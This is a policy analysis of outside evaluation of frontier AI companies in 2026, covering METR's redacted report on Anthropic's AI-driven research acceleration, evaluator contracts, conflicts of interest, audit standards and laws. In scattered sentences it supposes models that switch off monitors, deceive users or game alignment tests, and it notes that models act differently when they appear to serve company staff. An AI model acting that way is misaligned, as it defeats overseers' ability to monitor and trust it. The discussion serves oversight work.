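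Anthropic did well on this check in at least one case. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological requests. News of the gap would have helped attackers while it was open. Afterwards it was mostly embarrassing, and Anthropic published it anyway. Mowshowitz praised the company for revealing alarming facts it could have withheld, though he had to presume that it wasn't silently omitting the worst ones.

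The camps disagree mainly about what developers should withhold, and from whom, because it could help rivals. Those who would keep the model in-house would limit what evaluators see as well as what the public reads. Supporters of graded access would also limit what the public reads, but would give more detail to recipients who can protect it. Supporters of near-parity accept that developers may leave a training method out of a published report for this reason, but not that they may hide it from evaluators. They also want evaluators to be free to say that something is missing.

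### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment was a hard case because the evidence METR needed also showed how Anthropic improves its models. METR wanted to know whether those models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing the company's research. If AI takes over enough of that work, each generation of models could build the next one more quickly. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and many fear that safety work would not keep up.

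Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. The work therefore began two months before Anthropic announced METR's embedded team. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although the companies it assesses give it free use of their models.

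*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. Anthropic supplied measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, its own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not use the unreleased models and had not asked to, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected.

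The table gives METR's main results, as Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report them. The capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, is Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI.

| What METR estimated | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025** | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
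| **Growth of the capability index since October 2025, compared with its earlier growth** | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8; anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions |
| **Growth of the index when METR included every developer's models** | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others |
| **Share of the acceleration due to AI** | About 80% | A subjective estimate that METR calls substantially uncertain |

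An index growing at 1.9 times its old rate gains in one year what previously took nearly two. This estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range by changing its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger.

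METR based its overall figure of about 2 on the index and other evidence, some of which is not public. Most of the team agreed with the figure, but not everyone.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but the two figures could both be right. For example, 55% of the time needed to improve a model might go on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other 45% on waiting for training runs and other things that AI doesn't speed up. The whole process would then take 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12, or about half as long as before.

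The share due to AI is harder to estimate. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

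### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted widely, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it did so to avoid helping rivals move faster.

METR's account of its process includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, this table and notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but not always what kind of evidence is missing, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what was redacted.

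Mowshowitz notes that METR reported no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power, that would clearly stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Someone who expects a bottleneck within a year therefore can't check whether METR considered it properly.

Anthropic did allow METR to publish the scores of internal models, which outsiders could not have obtained by testing released products. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. The internal models' scores make that explanation much harder to defend. Including the most recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

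Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, because if it listed what made its research faster, its rivals could try the same things. METR was able to say in its *Frontier Risk Report* in the spring that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise. But much of the evidence in that project concerned monitoring, and evidence about the speed of research is far more useful to a competitor.

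Avoiding embarrassment doesn't seem to have been the main motive either. Anthropic let METR publish the headline finding, even though it was awkward for a company that was about to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive had just called for slower progress.

The redactions still significantly weakened the report. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." It said that much of the evidence it could not share had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. An evaluator can summarise clear evidence with little loss, but hiding ambiguous evidence does more harm because other analysts might reach a different conclusion from it.

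Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could show other companies how to go faster. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought they were acceptable if the alternative was no report. That seems right for a first assessment, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement. Anthropic could promise to review each redaction after a year, by which time rivals may have found many of the same methods themselves.

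### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR published a second report the same day, about a statement in Anthropic's August risk report. The rival argument is much weaker here. In the public version, as Brinsa quotes it, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) paraphrased the claim similarly when the report came out.

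According to Brinsa, the private version was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

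The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. Anthropic could have written that its best estimate was slightly under 2 and probably too high, but that the true figure might still be above 2. Publishing this would not have shown a rival how to speed up its research or helped an attacker.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy defines "dramatic acceleration" by two conditions. Progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Working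 only from the redacted public version of the report, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

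Anthropic could fairly object that "twice as fast" has two meanings. The August claim compared the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's November estimate compared recent progress with past progress. If the company now moves at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it would move at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast. This difference is a good reason not to treat METR's figure as proof that the August claim was wrong, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's public and private descriptions of its own estimate left such different impressions.

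The public learned about the difference twelve weeks after the risk report came out, and only because METR had read both versions. That same week, Anthropic told potential investors in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies can face lawsuits for leaving serious risks out of such filings, which may be why Anthropic warned investors more bluntly than it had warned readers of the risk report.

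### What evaluators may publish

METR's agreement with Anthropic gave it the right to say that something was missing, but evaluators have often had weaker terms. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, evaluators could use their work in research publications only if the use was non-commercial, disclosed nothing confidential, and had OpenAI's prior written approval. OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

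Confidential information included the terms of the agreement and everything an evaluator produced with a model that OpenAI had not publicly released by the proposed publication date. If an evaluator had found that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people, OpenAI's decision to shelve the model would have kept that finding confidential under such a contract. Another, less restrictive excerpt lifts confidentiality from most information after two years, unless it is a trade secret, and exempts published research on the publicly available version of a model.

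Evaluators got better terms for the pilots of November 2026. The table compares them with the earlier contracts and with METR's agreement with Anthropic.

| | What the company can do | What limits it | What evaluators can say about the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's contracts, 2025** | Refuse approval for a publication | In one excerpt, most confidentiality ends after two years | The excerpts grant no right to describe them |
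| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion | An unfavourable finding is not enough of a reason | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Request redactions of non-public information; bar all results on internal-only models | Transluce has editorial control, and a board committee gets the full findings | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
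| **METR at Anthropic** | Redact any non-public information | METR has sole control of its methods and conclusions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded subversion and one on tests, internal use and detection. Both will list the questions it couldn't assess. The terms Mowshowitz quotes allow Apollo to say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told the evaluators, and to explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Apollo calls the right to explain its conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

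The protection for unfavourable findings may be hard to enforce. Suppose Apollo discovers that one program used in training rewarded a model for switching off its monitor. Apollo would have to describe the program to explain the finding, and OpenAI could honestly call the program confidential. OpenAI could then remove the description without objecting to the finding. Readers would learn that training had rewarded subversion, but not how, or whether OpenAI's fix was likely to work. That is still far better than a contract under which they might learn nothing.

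The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction, because it applies whatever the result is. Transluce might find that a released model rarely deceives its users and that an unreleased one does so often. The public would see only the first finding. Transluce could say that the restriction had affected its conclusions, and an attentive reader might guess why, but people shouldn't have to guess that there is a safety problem.

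OpenAI could replace the ban with a narrower rule that lets Transluce publish only whether the internal model did better or worse than the released one on each type of behaviour. A rival would learn very little from that without the scores, a description of the model or details of how OpenAI had trained it.

### One finding, four audiences

A company can share different parts of a single finding with different audiences. The invented model Heron, with its jump in biology, can serve as an example. Suppose the private biosecurity group sends Heron 200 requests that its biology filters should block, all worded in the same unusual style, and 12 get through.

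| Audience | What it receives | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator** | The requests, Heron's answers, the design of the filters and a record of every attempt | What to test next, and whether a fix works |
| **Company's board** | The failure rate, an expert's view of how serious the 12 answers were, any objections from staff, and the cost of delay | Whether to postpone the launch |
| **Government institute** | Everything the board gets, a description of the style of wording and, on a secure system, the requests themselves | Whether other companies' models have the same weakness, and whether real groups could exploit it |
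| **Public** | The number of tests and failures, what the company did about them, the result of the retest, and a statement of what it left out | Whether to trust the model and the company |

The board doesn't need the requests, because nobody on it will repair the filters. The government institute needs them because it can try them on other companies' models. The evaluator's contract would probably stop it from warning those companies directly.

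The company should tell the evaluator, the board and the government at once, but it can wait to tell the public until it has fixed the filters, provided that the wait has a time limit. Without a limit, a company that never finished the repair would never have to disclose the problem. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessments provide for "responsible disclosure periods", an idea borrowed from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw commonly give the maker a fixed time to repair it before they publish.

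The public needs the actual numbers, and publishing them would not show an attacker what to type. If a company's filters fail to block 12 of 200 test requests, or 6%, someone who makes 50 separate attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. If the company repairs the filters and they then block all 200 requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three. At that rate, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Reporting only that the filters blocked every request in the retest would be accurate, but it would leave out that 200 requests are too few to rule out this risk.

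Britain's Parliament is now testing whether a company will accept such tiers. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

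The same day, Byrne (2026), in a reply also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He added that the company's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI firms put competition ahead of public safety.

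Byrne has the better argument on this point. Anthropic's stated reason is about rivals, and a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models. To refuse a confidential copy, the company would have to argue that the committee might leak it. That risk is real, since politicians and their staff rarely have an AI laboratory's security. But Anthropic could reduce it by letting members read the report in a secure room. It could also let specialists at AISI, with which it already works, read the report and brief the committee on whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

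The US Congress has a stronger tool, the subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over documents. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees.

### Figures that companies volunteer

Many disputes over redaction concern how a company improved its models. Companies can more easily publish how much the models improved, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did so using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

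To calculate it, a tester shows a model a passage and records the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would score 2. A fair comparison of companies' models has to use the same passages and adjust for the different sizes of the pieces into which the models divide text.

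In November, OpenAI released data on the perplexity of its models over time, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign". On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

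Anthropic answered four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

These objections apply more strongly to using perplexity as a legal or voluntary limit than to publishing it. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its work and use tools, making it a much better programmer without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If companies agreed to limit only perplexity, they could keep improving their models in this way. They could also game the limit by making a model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without reducing its useful abilities. A company that wanted to look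 advanced would instead train its model on those passages.

Publishing perplexity has some advantages. Attackers can't use the figure, and rivals can learn from it roughly how far ahead a company is but not how it got there. If a company published a series of figures that included its internal-only models, outsiders could see whether the gap between its private and public models was growing. Perplexity would be most useful when published with a broader index like the one METR used, because a large rise in the index with little change in perplexity would suggest that the gains had come from something other than better text prediction.

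Outsiders would also need a way to check the figures. If they have access to output probabilities, they can calculate a released model's perplexity themselves, but for an internal-only model they have to trust the company. An embedded evaluator could solve this by bringing passages the company has never seen, running them through the model on the company's machines, and publishing only the score.

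Better figures might not settle the largest arguments. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports better access to indicators of how far AI has automated AI research, and describes existing evidence as insufficient. But it warns that people who start from different assumptions about how research works may interpret the same new data differently. Two analysts could accept that Anthropic's index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and still disagree about whether the rise will continue if only one of them expects computing power to run short. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis that might help them decide.

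## Who should choose the evaluators and set the terms

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic also decided to leave AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI decided how much of its training Apollo could examine. Each company chose its evaluators, set the terms and kept the power to change them. Finally, the three camps disagree about whether developers should keep that power.

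### Who picks and who pays

Anthropic mainly looks for expertise and independence in an evaluator. Expertise includes knowing how tests go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. Independence, to Anthropic, means owning no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic itself judges whether a candidate meets them.

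*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that no customer has a larger deployment than Accenture of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The fee is probably a smaller problem than Accenture's other ties to AI. Even if Accenture received the entire $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years, the fee would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Accenture's staff work with Anthropic's product, and the company makes money by helping other businesses adopt AI. A report that frightened those businesses could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation contract is worth.

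Anthropic concedes that evaluation shouldn't work this way. It would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or governments, but says neither source exists yet.

A smaller evaluator has more reason to worry about losing the fee. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for three more years. If an honest but harsh report raises its chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%, the report has an expected cost of $9 million, even if the developer never threatens the firm. If a pooled fund paid the firm and an outside body assigned its work, the same report would cost it nothing.

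In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that concealed large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI evaluators would probably exclude Accenture.

METR takes no payment from AI companies and turns down gifts from frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Its donors include foundations and AISI, and it earns a little from advising the European AI Office. Gyges objects that METR still accepts free model use, which is worth millions of dollars because it is the main thing the companies sell. METR can't spend it on salaries, but would have trouble doing its research without it. A contract could fix the amount of free use in advance, so that a developer couldn't cut it after an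 unwelcome report.

### Friends, funders and former colleagues

Critics worry about more than financial ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and whose members have long supported work on AI risk. Critics also point to personal ties with the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

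METR notes that it refuses company funding and says that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to test its models.

Gyges finds this inadequate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also notes that the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large supporter of AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR grew, and later funded a programme at the research institute RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that this money was always meant for METR but admits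 having no proof.

The two complaints about METR imply opposite biases. People who believe that AI could end humanity might exaggerate a danger, while people with friends at Anthropic might play one down. METR's published reviews don't fit either pattern well, since METR called part of Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still judged the risk to be very low. This is somewhat reassuring about the reports METR has written, but it can't show whether friendship affected which subjects METR chose to examine.

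METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Readers can learn from a disclosure that a bias is possible, but not how large it is. A second evaluator with different ties would help more than disclosure. METR and Accenture have very different funders, staff and clients, so if they examined the same claim separately and agreed, their agreement would be less likely to come from a shared loyalty.

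Cooling-off rules cover people who move between developers and evaluators. A former employee of the developer may judge their own or their friends' work, and an evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer may go easy on it. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. OpenAI's embedded pilots also include cooling-off periods.

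A strict ban on hiring from developers would hurt a field this small, because former employees know where the problems are likely to be. A narrower rule could bar them from assessing their old employer for a year but let them assess its rivals. Evaluators who leave to join a developer could face a longer wait, since this would not deprive evaluation groups of expertise, although it might make evaluator jobs harder to fill.

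Friendships can also form after the work begins. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, join the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people they like. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all. The conversations that make embedding useful also make it harder for evaluators to stay detached. An evaluator could have colleagues who never enter the building write the conclusions, or it could rotate its embedded staff, though newcomers would need weeks to learn their way around.

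### Access is not evidence

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still produce little of value. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point and asks how to ensure useful results now that major developers have promised to let outsiders see their operations.

Suppose two teams each spend six weeks inside a company and find no sabotage by its AI agents. The first team reads whatever looks interesting. The second plants 50 fake acts of sabotage in a copy of the records and finds 45 of them with its search method. If the real records had contained three acts as easy to spot as the fakes, the second team would have had a one in 1,000 chance of missing all three. The first team had the same access, but nobody can work out its chance of missing them.

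Chiodo similarly complains that an auditor who receives a million documents gets no more done than one who receives none. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand.

The evaluator's identity may change the model's behaviour. Krywko describes research in which Transluce gave models identical tasks but varied who they appeared to be working for. When they appeared to be working for AI company employees, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average. An embedded evaluator who logs in as staff might therefore see slightly better behaviour than an outsider would, and should probably test under more than one identity.

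Few groups can do this work. METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and it already has assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If six developers each wanted a team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people, about as many as METR employs in total, including administrators.

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients and could take on some of the work. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rival developers would have the skills, but they also have the strongest motive to steal secrets or exaggerate a fault.

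A developer can influence the result through the choice of tests as well as the choice of evaluator. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that the companies that create and sell AI also play a key role in designing and promoting the tests, which they use for marketing as well as governance. An independent evaluator who relies on a developer's favourite benchmark may miss whatever the benchmark misses.

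Governments are working on shared ways to measure advanced AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption. Agreed practices would give a regulator or a customer some basis for judging an evaluator's competence without having to accept the developer's opinion.

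### Two proposals for common standards

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. It sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and what it can disclose. An evaluator can point to the standard when a developer offers worse terms, which is easier than negotiating each contract from scratch.

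A report that meets AEF-1 gives readers grounds to believe that the evaluator worked under acceptable conditions. It doesn't certify that the tests were well designed, let alone that the model is safe. For example, a badly designed biology quiz would be no more informative if fully independent evaluators ran it.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask for much more. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and compare its systems and conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, how it protects its secrets and how its leaders make safety decisions. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

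The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They measure how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions, unlike the access levels described earlier (AL1 to AL3), which measure what evaluators can use and see.

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues want it as the baseline for all frontier AI.
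- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the organisation. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- **AAL-3** would have auditors take still less on trust, but neither the technology nor the institutions for it exist yet.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. It isn't feasible yet either.

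METR's November assessment of Anthropic probably comes close to AAL-2 on the one subject it covered, since METR saw a lot of internal data and interviewed staff. But Anthropic supplied the measurements, and an auditor at that level could not rule out that the company had chosen them selectively. The phrase "independently audited" doesn't convey this limit, because it could describe any of the four levels.

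To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues call for them to disclose their financial relationships, and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and the companies they audit, in either direction. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for the most accommodating auditor. They also urge research into ways of paying auditors that don't leave them dependent on the company. An accreditation scheme would certify auditors' skills, and a nonprofit body with government backing could inspect auditors and revoke their accreditation. The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee financial auditors.

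Audit reports would also state the conditions under which their conclusions held, and would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, if auditors had cleared a model on the assumption that it had no internet access, the clearance would end when the company connected it.

Many contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that might get more business from such a system. The recommendations on payment and accreditation therefore deserve close examination, although they would constrain auditors at least as much as developers.

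### What the rules required in December 2026

Very little of this is law. The table covers the main rules, and only on the subject of outside evaluation.

| Rule | Status | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Binding | Evaluate its most capable models, in-house if it prefers, and admit the European Commission's evaluators on demand |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Voluntary | Bring in qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
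| **White House Accord on Super Intelligence** | Voluntary | Hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| **California's SB 53** | Binding since January 2026 | Disclose how it uses outside evaluators |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; no outside audit |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | Binding from the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

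The EU Code of Practice covers access in the most detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, or they can refuse, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance another way. Signatories agree to have outside evaluators test a model as part of the risk assessment before its release in Europe. The evaluators must know the relevant field, have experience testing models and be able to protect confidential information.

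The first exception covers a model at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. The second applies if the developer searches early, for instance with a public call, and can't find anyone qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions depend on the developer's own judgement. The shortage of evaluators could also make the second easy to claim, although a company would struggle to claim it while METR or SecureBio was offering to do the work.

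Under the Code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access and information, which can include a helpful-only model or a view of the model's internals. The Code doesn't specify when each is appropriate, but it does set at least 20 business days as an appropriate length of time for most risks and methods. Signatories also agree not to store or analyse an evaluator's test questions and results without permission. After release, they should give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

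The AI Act itself gives the Commission a stronger power. If a developer's documents don't settle whether it is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer doesn't choose the evaluator or decide when the evaluation ends. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

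It is less clear whether this power applies to models that stay inside a company, because the Act mainly governs models on the European market and exempts some research. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the exemption covered the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had attacked outside systems. The Commission may soon have to take a position, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

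Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, which gives the White House Accord of 29 September a deadline. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should check against. Since the Accord is voluntary, a company that missed the deadline would be embarrassed but not fined.

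California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that it had used none. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer would risk breaking it by inventing or exaggerating an evaluation.

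New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but it gives no outsider a right to test a model. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An annual audit is well suited to checking whether a company keeps its promises, but it is a poor way to test models that may change every week, and auditors could do much of the audit from documents without using a model.

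### Bills that would put the government inside

Three major AI proposals were pending in Congress on 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would change outside access the most, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A company couldn't choose them, stop paying them or ask them to leave. This arrangement is much closer to the banking supervision that Amodei offered as a precedent than METR's position at Anthropic is. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until the middle of 2028.

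Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Evaluators' findings would then go to somebody who could stop a launch, a power no embedded evaluator has today. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act provides for evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Without a licence requirement, new evaluators could start quickly, which matters when there are so few, but developers would also be free to choose a weak evaluator.

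### Should access be a legal duty?

The main argument for compulsion is that evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill have the least protection when they find something serious. Torchbearer Community, a group concerned about AI risks, notes that evaluators rely on the companies for access, timing and the terms of their confidentiality agreements. Its co-founder Gabriel Alfour adds that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary transparency is good but rests "only" on their goodwill.

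Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly expelled an evaluator for a bad finding. But evaluators can become cautious without seeing that happen, and a developer can achieve much the same result by narrowing an evaluator's next project. Apollo says OpenAI narrowed a project Apollo was already working on.

A legal duty would also impose the same delay on rivals. In the earlier invented example, a self-interested company would refuse a worthwhile test because it would gain 3 units and lose 4.1. Suppose that 3 units of the loss came from falling behind rivals who didn't wait. If the law made every rival undergo the same test, the company would lose only 1.1 units and would want the test too. This works only if the law reaches all the important rivals, and an American law wouldn't bind a developer in China that sold nothing in the United States.

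Supporters of discretion reply that nobody yet knows what a law should require. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to game such tests. A legally required audit might then produce a certificate that people trust even though it means very little.

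The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with its members. The White House has also leaned toward letting the companies decide. One official told Curi, "These people are not 12-year-olds," and said the companies have the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they want.

A legal minimum might also become the most that companies offer. If a law required 20 days of black-box testing, a company's lawyers could reasonably ask why it should volunteer staff interviews and training records that might later appear in a lawsuit. The most revealing access so far has come from voluntary agreements. No American law required Anthropic to let METR study its research, or required four companies to show METR their best internal models.

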